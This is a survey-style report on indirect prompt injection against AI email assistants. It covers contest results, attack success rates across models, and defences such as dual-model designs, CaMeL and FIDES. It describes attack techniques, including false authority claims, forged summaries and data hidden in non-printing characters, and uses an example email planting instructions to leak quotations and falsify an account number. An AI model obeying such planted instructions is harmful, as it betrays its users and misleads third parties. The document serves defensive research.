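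Nearly 19% of the emails that a detector flagged led to a tool call, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. Wording clear enough to direct the model is often clear enough to give the attack away, so participants had to trade effectiveness against stealth. Detectors flagged 21,400 emails that produced a fully correct call, stopping about seven in eight attacks that would otherwise have worked.

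The success rate per submission is a poor measure of whether a determined attacker gets in, because it counts every failed experiment on the way to a working email. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report, for each combination, the share of teams trying it that eventually beat it. At Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the classifier, 53% spotlighting, 44% TaskTracker and 32% the judge, while one in six beat all the defences combined.

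Teams that succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the number of failures varied hugely between teams. Sending about 500 emails to one clerk would attract attention, but an attacker who can subscribe to the same product can practise on their own mailbox first.

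GPT-4o-mini was harder to attack than Phi-3, possibly because of its instruction-hierarchy training, though the two models differ in many other ways. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini resisted best at Level 1, where the context held only two emails. Attacks worked more often when it held ten, so the training may be less effective in long contexts, which are usual for a real assistant that searches a mailbox. Almost no attack worked on Phi-3 when a long context was spotlighted, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting stopped the model from reading the emails properly, which would also make the assistant useless to its user.

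For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's prompt, added defensive instructions and delimiters to every set-up, and removed imitation role markers from the emails. They also blocked the main phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. On Phi-3, the published leaderboard shows 23 teams beating the classifier at Level 1 and three beating the full set. Because the organisers changed so much at once, the results don't show which change helped. Attackers also had only five weeks to find new wording.

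### The same emails on newer models

Abdelnabi and colleagues also used the collected emails, unchanged, to test four models that the contest had not used, and counted unauthorised tool calls. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. The rate was 32% on Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters, even though Meta had trained it specifically to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions.

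Some of these models had seemed nearly immune on older benchmarks. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 on benchmarks that test agents. Such benchmarks typically insert a few fixed phrases into many documents, and a developer can train a model to resist those phrases without making it resist a persuasive email. The contest's emails also worked in settings other than email. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 37% of the time when a coding agent found them in a data file. Versions that a language model had rewritten for other goals led to a file upload in 28% of cases and the deletion of a calendar entry in 45%.

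Testing with old emails can still understate the danger from new ones, so Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the second phase's successful attacks into 12 families of technique, such as false claims of authority and forged summaries, and write 500 new emails based on them. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 wrote each email without learning whether the earlier ones had worked. Contestants had used such feedback to turn failed attacks into successful ones, so an attacker who used it would probably do better.

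### Why the percentages do not form one scale

| Figure | Out of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All main-phase submissions, including failed experiments | Reaching the context, escaping any detector and a correct tool call |
| 17% | Teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini at Level 4 with all defences | One complete success, after any number of attempts |
| 32%, 47% and 58% | Contest emails sent again to models nobody had aimed them at | An unauthorised tool call, with no detector |
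| 2% and 18% | 500 new emails written by a model without feedback | An unauthorised tool call, with no detector |
| 99.4% | Main-phase emails that had made a model call the tool | A flag from the judge |

The 58% for GPT-4o and the 0.8% for the main phase do not show how much more vulnerable GPT-4o is than the contest's models, because the main-phase figure includes thousands of half-finished attempts and counts an attack as successful only if every step worked. Similarly, the 2% for GPT-5.2 and the 22.8% for GPT-5 come from different emails, so the difference may owe as much to the attacks as to the models.

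The figures don't measure the chance that the printing firm will lose data. That chance depends first on whether anyone attacks the firm, which no contest can measure. It also depends on what the assistant can do, since no attack would have succeeded at any level if the assistant could not send email. The participants also knew the clerk's question in advance, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to write an email that the assistant would retrieve for many possible questions.

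### Injection rates for the models of 2026

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 are now several generations old. *LLMail-Inject* compares its contest with another large one, reported by Zou, Lin and colleagues, in which about 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. That contest tested no defences outside the models. Although it was published in 2026, it ran at about the same time as LLMail-Inject, so it doesn't describe the current models either.

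More recent figures come from a series of contests run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest with 464 participants, 272,000 attack attempts and 41 scenarios. Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to at least some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, with scenarios such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

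Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from this series. TechFeed describes it as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, and says it replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The corresponding rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives rates of 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

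By December 2026, Google's newest models had reached a similar level. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan's public risk tracker, which measured success over 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, and a firm that picks an open model for its price or privacy may get a level of resistance that the leading companies surpassed some time ago.

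In August 2026, OpenAI's own published tests found that instructions planted in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while direct attacks by the user succeeded only about 0.05% of the time (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). October's figures for GPT-6 Sol correspond to success rates of 2.87% for indirect attacks and 0.01% for direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Instruction-hierarchy training has apparently worked much better for keeping users from overriding developers than for keeping strangers' emails from influencing the model.

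OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests ranked the models differently. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna was the most robust of three GPT-5.6 versions, at 2.94%, and Sol was the least robust. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used, Sol was the most robust and Luna the least, at 43.9% over 15 attempts. A firm choosing between Luna and Sol could therefore have picked either one, depending on which results it used.

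Attack success rates for the same model also vary with the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, reports that all 200 attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 has since improved on this, and The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

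Repeated attempts still help the attacker, as they did in LLMail-Inject, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried. Similarly, an attacker who sends one email to 100,000 mailboxes cannot count on a 0.2% success rate producing 200 victims, because the email will tend to succeed or fail together across mailboxes with the same model and safeguards.

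The contest's absolute success rates are therefore out of date for the best commercial models. Its finding about text classifiers has held up better, since businesslike wording still got past Copilot's classifiers in the ReLeak attacks of 2026. Its warning about fixed test sets also applies to the newer benchmarks, because a company that measures itself against 1,130 known attacks may come to resist those better than unfamiliar ones. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, which sells security services, also says its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts this.

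### Building origin into the model

Like the defences in LLMail-Inject, the one proposed in *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) leaves the model itself unchanged. It labels each part of the prompt with its origin and signs the label cryptographically, so that an attacker cannot forge one. In 300 tests with two companies' models, the labels and an instruction to respect them cut successful attacks from 260 to none. But the attacks were simple imitations of boundaries and system notes, and Peh did not test instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Software can check the signature to confirm that a label is authentic, but the defence still depends on the model following the instruction to respect the labels.

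In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tried to remove that choice by changing the model. The host application gives each token one of four origins, which the researchers call rings: the developer's instructions (0), the model's own earlier output (1), the user's words and other trusted content (2), and untrusted outside content (3). The model adds a learned signal for the origin to its internal representation of the token. The origin also affects *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. For tokens i and j, the modified model computes the score

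score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part, as in an ordinary model, compares two lists of d numbers, q and k, computed from the tokens and their surroundings. The second part, B, depends only on the two tokens' rings. When a token from the user or the model's own answer would draw on untrusted text, B is a large negative number at the start of training. Because the model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, subtracting 10 from a token's score cuts its weight relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000. An attacker can change the email's k values by changing its words, but can't change its ring.

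Zhang, Huang and Gu adapted four open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. They first retrained each model on ordinary tasks with origin labels, then on 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injection. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the success rate on attacks like those in training fell from 32.5% to 0.7%. On three sets of unfamiliar attacks, it fell from 17–24% to 0.03% or less. With the same training but without the new components, the rates on the unfamiliar sets were as high as 8.6%, so the architecture contributed to the reduction.

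The researchers also tested attacks optimised against the finished model with full knowledge of its internals. They used two methods, one of which was Neural Exec, which RSAC had used against Apple's on-device model. Both methods succeeded about half the time on the original Llama 3 and less than 2% of the time on the modified one. This is a much harder test than replaying old emails, but they ran it on only one of the four models.

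When Zhang, Huang and Gu switched off B in the finished Llama 3 model, the success rate of the familiar attacks rose to 72%, more than twice the rate for the original model. Almost all of the model's protection came from being unable to draw on untrusted text, and it had apparently not learned to read that text as data. Legitimate text with the same label is suppressed just as thoroughly, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

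This nearly rules the defence out for a summariser. The printing firm's mail client can identify the whole email containing invoice 4417 as external. If it labels the email untrusted, the model can barely use the amount and due date, which the clerk wants, but if it labels the email trusted, the model treats any planted instruction the same way as the invoice. The training examples avoided this problem by labelling only the planted sentence as untrusted and the surrounding document as trusted. In a real email, someone would first have to find that sentence, and a host that had found it could delete it instead.

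The researchers' measure of usefulness does not test whether the modified models can still summarise a document labelled untrusted. It compares them with the originals on 805 general requests, and a score of 50% means that a judge preferred each equally often. Llama 3 scored 48.8%, Qwen 2.5 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%, so two of the three larger models kept roughly their old quality on general requests.

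The method also requires control over the model's weights. The printing firm could not add it to a commercial model it reaches over the internet, so it would have to wait for the provider to do so or run an open model. If the provider did add it, the provider would depend on every host application to label its text correctly, including text that had passed through another assistant.

Zhang, Huang and Gu suggest dividing outside content into more rings, training models with origin signals from the start, or partly suppressing doubtful text and sending it to a detector. More rings would help with sources that are wholly trustworthy or wholly unnecessary, but not with a supplier's email, which the clerk needs and the supplier controls. Partial suppression would let the model read the invoice, but it would also let through some of the attacker's influence and leave the decision to a detector,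 with the misses and false alarms that LLMail-Inject measured. Guarantees enforced outside the model avoid this problem by limiting what the assistant can do after it reads the email.

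## Designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

A developer can also assume that a supplier's email will sometimes mislead the model, and decide beforehand what a misled model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement with current models, so each of their six patterns restricts the tasks an agent can do in order to firmly limit what injected text can trigger.

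As a test case, suppose hidden text in the email about the printing firm's invoice, number 4417, instructs the AI component to find quotations from the supplier's competitors, send them to the supplier, and put a false bank account number in any summary. The clerk asks either "summarise this" or "summarise this and forward it to accounts", where "it" means the summary.

### Patterns that suit an email assistant

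In the *action-selector* pattern, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so the supplier's text cannot influence it. The model also cannot summarize text it doesn't receive, so the pattern suits requests like "file this under invoices".

With *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside content. For a summary, the plan is to read the open message and show the result. For the forwarding request, the plan also includes one email to accounts. The planted text cannot add a search or a second email, but it can change what the planned email says, and who receives it if the plan leaves the recipient blank.

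The pattern rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a minor limitation for an email assistant, because an outsider's message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The plan still needs some flexibility, because a request such as "Tell my regular collaborators I'm on holiday" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify.

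A harder case is "reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", because the user is asking the assistant to search the mailbox and reply to an outsider. Planted text can make the assistant look for extra material and hide it in the reply as non-printing characters while still following the plan.

*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model call that may return only a restricted answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use an example similar to the printing firm's, in which an agent finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. Each call answers only whether its file is an invoice, so an instruction planted in a file can at most cause that file to be counted as one. Another model then writes and sends the email. That step is safe only if the model doesn't read the files it is sending, because it could otherwise follow instructions planted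 in them.

The *context-minimisation* pattern guards against a hostile request rather than a hostile document. The model converts the user's request into a query, and the host deletes the request before the model handles the results. This would probably have hampered SearchLeak, because the host would have deleted the instruction to put a subject line into an image address before the model received the subject line. However, the answer can no longer reflect how the user phrased the question.

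### One model reads and another acts

The remaining two patterns build on a *dual-model* arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, connects the two.

For the forwarding request, the privileged model requests a summary of the open email from the orchestrator. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $SUMMARY and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests an email to accounts with $SUMMARY as the body, and the orchestrator inserts the text when it sends the message. Even if the quarantined model follows the planted instructions completely, it cannot search the mailbox or send anything,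 and nothing it writes reaches the privileged model, which can do both.

This design protects the choice of actions but not all of the data those actions use. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a purchase order to the contact named in the supplier's email. The quarantined model extracts an address, the orchestrator stores it as $CONTACT, and the privileged model sends the order there without processing the address itself. The supplier has chosen the recipient, even though both models worked as designed.

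### CaMeL, a program written before the email is read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a check on where each piece of data goes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the forwarding request, the program might amount to three lines:

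```
text = read(open_message)
summary = reader("Summarise this", text)
send(summary, to=accounts)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the quarantined model wherever "reader" appears in the program, and it makes the tool calls itself. Emails cannot add lines to the program once it has been written.

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Its capabilities are tags that the interpreter attaches to each value and passes on to any value computed from it. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which granted access to files. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In the purchase-order example, it could refuse to send an internal document to an address that came from an outsider's email.

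Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that agents do much better when they can look at a result and then decide what to do next. CaMeL forbids this by requiring the whole program to be written first, which lowers the share of tasks it completes.

### FIDES and the arithmetic of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers that lets the agent decide step by step but tracks what has influenced it. Every piece of data has a label with two parts. *Integrity* records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). *Confidentiality* records who may read it.

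When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious value of each part:

(I₁, R₁) ⊔ (I₂, R₂) = (I₁ ⊔ I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here I is the integrity and R is the set of permitted readers. The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. The symbol ∩ keeps only the readers in both sets.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
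|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Clerk, supplier |
| Firm's purchase order | Trusted | Clerk, purchasing manager, accounts |
| Answer that compares them | Untrusted | Clerk |

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. An integrity rule allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it and everything passed to the tool are trusted. A confidentiality rule allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. If planted text got a competitor's quotation into an email to the supplier, that email would break the confidentiality rule regardless of what it said or how the model came to write it.

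Once a simple agent with these rules has read one outside email, its whole conversation counts as untrusted and it can no longer send anything. FIDES therefore borrows from the dual-model arrangement. If a tool returns data that would worsen the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other data stays visible. The model can have a quarantined model process the variable, or it can read the data directly, which worsens the conversation's label.

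In the clerk's forwarding request, the decision to send and the address of accounts are trusted because they come from the clerk. The summary is untrusted, so FIDES would block the email under the strict integrity rule. Costa and colleagues allow a finer rule that requires only the decision and the recipient to be trusted, not the body.

The confidentiality rule causes another difficulty. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The accounts department is neither, so the rule would stop the clerk from sharing an ordinary invoice with the people who pay it. A developer could label incoming invoices as readable by the whole firm. Alternatively, the policy could check only integrity, on the assumption that the user intended any disclosure that resulted from a trusted request.

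### Invoice 4417 under each design

| Design | "Summarise this" | "Summarise this and forward it to accounts" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing |
| Action-selector | Blocks the attack, but cannot summarise | Can forward the original email, but not a summary |
| Plan-then-execute | Blocks the search and the email to the supplier | Allows one email, to accounts |
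| Map-reduce with fixed fields | Shows only an amount, a date and an account number | Sends only those fields |
| Dual model | The model that reads the email has no tools | The model that sends the summary never reads it |
| CaMeL | The program contains no search and no email | Also checks whether the summary may go to accounts |
| FIDES | Blocks any tool call that an untrusted context leads to | Sends the summary if the policy accepts an untrusted body and accounts as a reader |

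Every restricted design stops the competitors' quotations from reaching the supplier. But where the table has a summary or an account number, the account number may still be the false one.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants done. They paired every user task with every injection task from the same setting and planted the attack in data that the agent would read. Code then checked whether the agent had completed each of the two tasks.

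The table gives their results with GPT-4o. Task completion is the percentage of user tasks the agent finished when it was not under attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
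| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues mainly compare FIDES with a basic agent under the same kind of checks, and FIDES completed eight percentage points more tasks. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the unprotected agent, which completed 84% of tasks to FIDES's 50%. The loss was much smaller in the office setting, the closest to the printing firm's assistant, where completion fell from 75% to 59%. Only 5% of office tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with about 44% of banking tasks.

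Better models reduce the loss in task completion. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points, and its completion rate in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. GPT-4o often confused the variables or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

The zero in the attack column depends on some judgement. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and discounted them because a check had already stopped the action or the policy permitted it. They also discounted attacks that altered the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality, a category that would include a falsified invoice summary.

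The labels also benefited from knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real developer has to label fields before knowing which ones attackers will use.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than marking outside text, repeating the user's request or restricting the list of tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found a much larger drop. With its policy checks on data turned on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its completion rate collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. The rerun also found near-perfect security with no drop in completed tasks for a rival system, RANDORI, so the comparison calls for some care. Still, it shows that separating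 the two models gave little protection in those 141 tests without the checks.

With the checks off, two further attacks succeeded on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model had written a program that read each instruction from the file and called whichever tool that instruction named. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such requests outside CaMeL's scope, because the user has asked the agent to obey the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four separately designed systems fail on largely the same few cases, and attributes this to a general limit of information tracking.

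### How much a restricted answer can carry

When a quarantined model must choose its answer from k possibilities, the answer carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which limits how much an attacker can pass on through the model.

| Permitted answer | Possibilities | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight folders | 8 | 3 bits |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | About 27 bits |
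| 100 characters of text, from a set of 64 | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 bits |

An answer of one or three bits is too small to hold a new instruction, but 100 characters are enough. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can let an untrusted "yes" influence an action but refuse an untrusted sentence. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, the planning model reads the answer, and if it is "yes", the quarantined model fills in the date and time. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so those results don't show how well it works.

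The limit also applies to each answer separately, so an agent that asks ten yes-or-no questions about one email can receive up to ten bits from the email's author. Map-reduce with one yes-or-no answer for each of 1,000 files yields 1,000 bits, but the author of one file controls only one of them.

Reducing the number of bits in an answer limits how much an attacker can communicate, but a short answer can still do harm. If the question is "should we pay this invoice?", a wrong "yes" pays the supplier £2,380. An account number is too short to contain an instruction, but a wrong one can still redirect the payment. A developer therefore has to consider what the program does with each possible answer, as well as how many possible answers there are.

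### False summaries, displayed answers and forged requests

None of these designs can guarantee that the summary of invoice 4417 is true. The clerk asked for a summary of the supplier's email, the quarantined model wrote one, and the host displayed it. No forbidden action occurred, and no data went to anyone who wasn't allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which their policy allows. They suggest that a stricter policy could require everything passed to a tool to be trusted. That would protect accounts from a false summary, but it would also block every other summary of an outsider's email.

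Forwarding the message makes the false account number more dangerous, because the accounts department then receives it from a colleague. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a quarantined model's draft can contain planted instructions for the next reader's assistant. The accounts department's assistant would be protected only if the message kept its "untrusted" label and the assistant's host enforced it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems for this reason. In its example, an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to another.

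FIDES normally checks tool calls but treats answers to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak and the attack on Superhuman, data leaked through the displayed answer. Costa and colleagues say that a developer can move the check to cover answers too. If the developer doesn't, the host has to prevent such leaks by displaying answers without remote images or active links.

CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user's request as trusted. If an attacker's link supplies that request, as in SearchLeak, CaMeL's privileged model will write a program that does what the attacker asked, and FIDES will label the decision as trusted.

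Finally, an outsider may learn confidential information from which actions the agent takes. If the agent sends a meeting invitation only when a confidential email mentions a merger, the person invited can infer that such an email exists. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would essentially bar an agent that had read anything confidential from taking any action an outsider could observe.

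### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

Someone has to label the data and write the rules. Costa and colleagues say that software can often infer labels, for instance from an email's recipient list or from the checks that mail servers make on a sender's address. Three general policies were enough for all of AgentDojo, but even a simple invoice needed a decision about whether the accounts department counts as a reader, and a firm has many such cases. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a host could upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier has passed it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The results of LLMail-Inject support that warning, since businesslike emails often got past its classifiers.

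*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a simpler rule in a system called FORGE. The agent may read any file, but it may not send an email if both untrusted text and sensitive data have flowed into its context. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta written as code. The rule stopped all five attempts at theft and allowed a harmless email in all five trials, while an instruction telling the model not to leak data failed all five times. The small number of trials matters less than usual because software applies the rule the same way every time. The test does not measure how often the rule would block legitimate work. For example, the printing firm's assistant could not email anyone the result of comparing invoice 4417 with a confidential purchase order.

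When a rule blocks something the user wants, the host can ask for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a reasonable burden for an email assistant on a desktop computer, where the user expects to review a message before sending it. Approval is much harder through a voice assistant. They advise against skipping approval for messages within the same organisation, because an attacker may want a colleague to receive a false request. They also doubt that even a careful user would notice data hidden in non-printing characters. The host can remove those characters with ordinary code before it shows the draft, but it cannot confirm for the user that an account number is right.

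Frequent requests for approval are risky because tired or annoyed people stop reading them. Stanley and colleagues try to make fewer requests in their system, GAAP. It asks the user whether a particular item of data may go to a particular recipient, stores the answer and applies it to later tasks. It also logs past disclosures. If the user has given an airline a passport number and later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number.

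GAAP treats the user's prompt as untrusted, so it should give some protection against a forged request to send private data to a new recipient through a tool. In tests, it blocked every attempt to disclose private data, including some that succeeded against other systems, and lowered task success by at most 10%. However, it protects only confidentiality, so it would not stop planted text from triggering an unwanted action that discloses nothing. Stored approvals also carry a risk, because once the clerk has allowed the firm's bank details to go to the supplier, a later email from the supplier could obtain them again without further approval.

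GAAP is a research prototype. Before it could be used widely, someone would have to describe who sees the data each tool receives. For example, saving a file online reveals it to the storage company, while sending an email reveals its contents to the mail provider and the recipient. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will write and check these descriptions in a public library. Users would also have to keep private details out of their prompts and refer to each detail by name instead.

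Other work from 2026 addresses CaMeL's practical weaknesses. CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, partly because some facts become known only when a tool is called. *CaMeLoT* adds checks before the program starts, which could prevent some tasks from stopping halfway. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The improvement Costa and colleagues saw with o1 supports this, but better planning will not help with tasks the policy forbids.

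### Official guidance

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, recommend a similar approach, based on *zero trust*, in a joint paper from August 2025. Under zero trust, no user, device or program gets access merely because it is inside the organisation's network, and each must repeatedly prove its identity and rights. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a policy catalogue, the paper sets out six principles: authentication and authorisation; restrictions on input and output; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and control; threat intelligence; and awareness.

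The design patterns are concrete ways to apply the first three principles. A quarantined model without tools is a kind of sandbox, and a yes-or-no answer is an output restriction. The agencies don't prescribe a technology, so a product could follow their principles with a text classifier and a permission check. Copilot had similar defenses when EchoLeak got past them. The agencies also ask for measures that CaMeL and FIDES don't provide, such as monitoring for attacks that succeed despite the defenses. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) quotes the paper's warning that "residual risks may remain" even in a system that follows every principle.

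The agencies rely more on human oversight than the designers do. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary of the paper, recommends human supervision of critical decisions. In the presentation *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025), BSI official Kühn advises against running such systems fully autonomously. Costa and colleagues see frequent approval requests as a weakness that attackers can exploit. The two positions are compatible if a host enforces routine limits in software and reserves human approval for a few important decisions, such as paying a new account.

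The US standards agency NIST is working on *control overlays* for AI, each of which selects and adapts controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, for a particular use. NIST says the overlays will be voluntary. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) outlined one of them in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a presentation for a public online event. It covers generative AI that an organisation's own staff use, for instance to write summaries with the help of retrieved documents. They listed indirect prompt injection among the risks of this use.

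That overlay remains a proposal. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project's page as updated on 20 October, offers only one outline for discussion, published in January, and it covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. (The project's new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.)

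Pillitteri and Vassilev showed how an overlay might work, but their example was model poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model itself. Their controls include least privilege, partitioning a system and validating its input. Least privilege would also help against planted instructions, as in the example of the access token limited to one open message. Input validation suits them less well, because an email with a false account number can still pass as valid.
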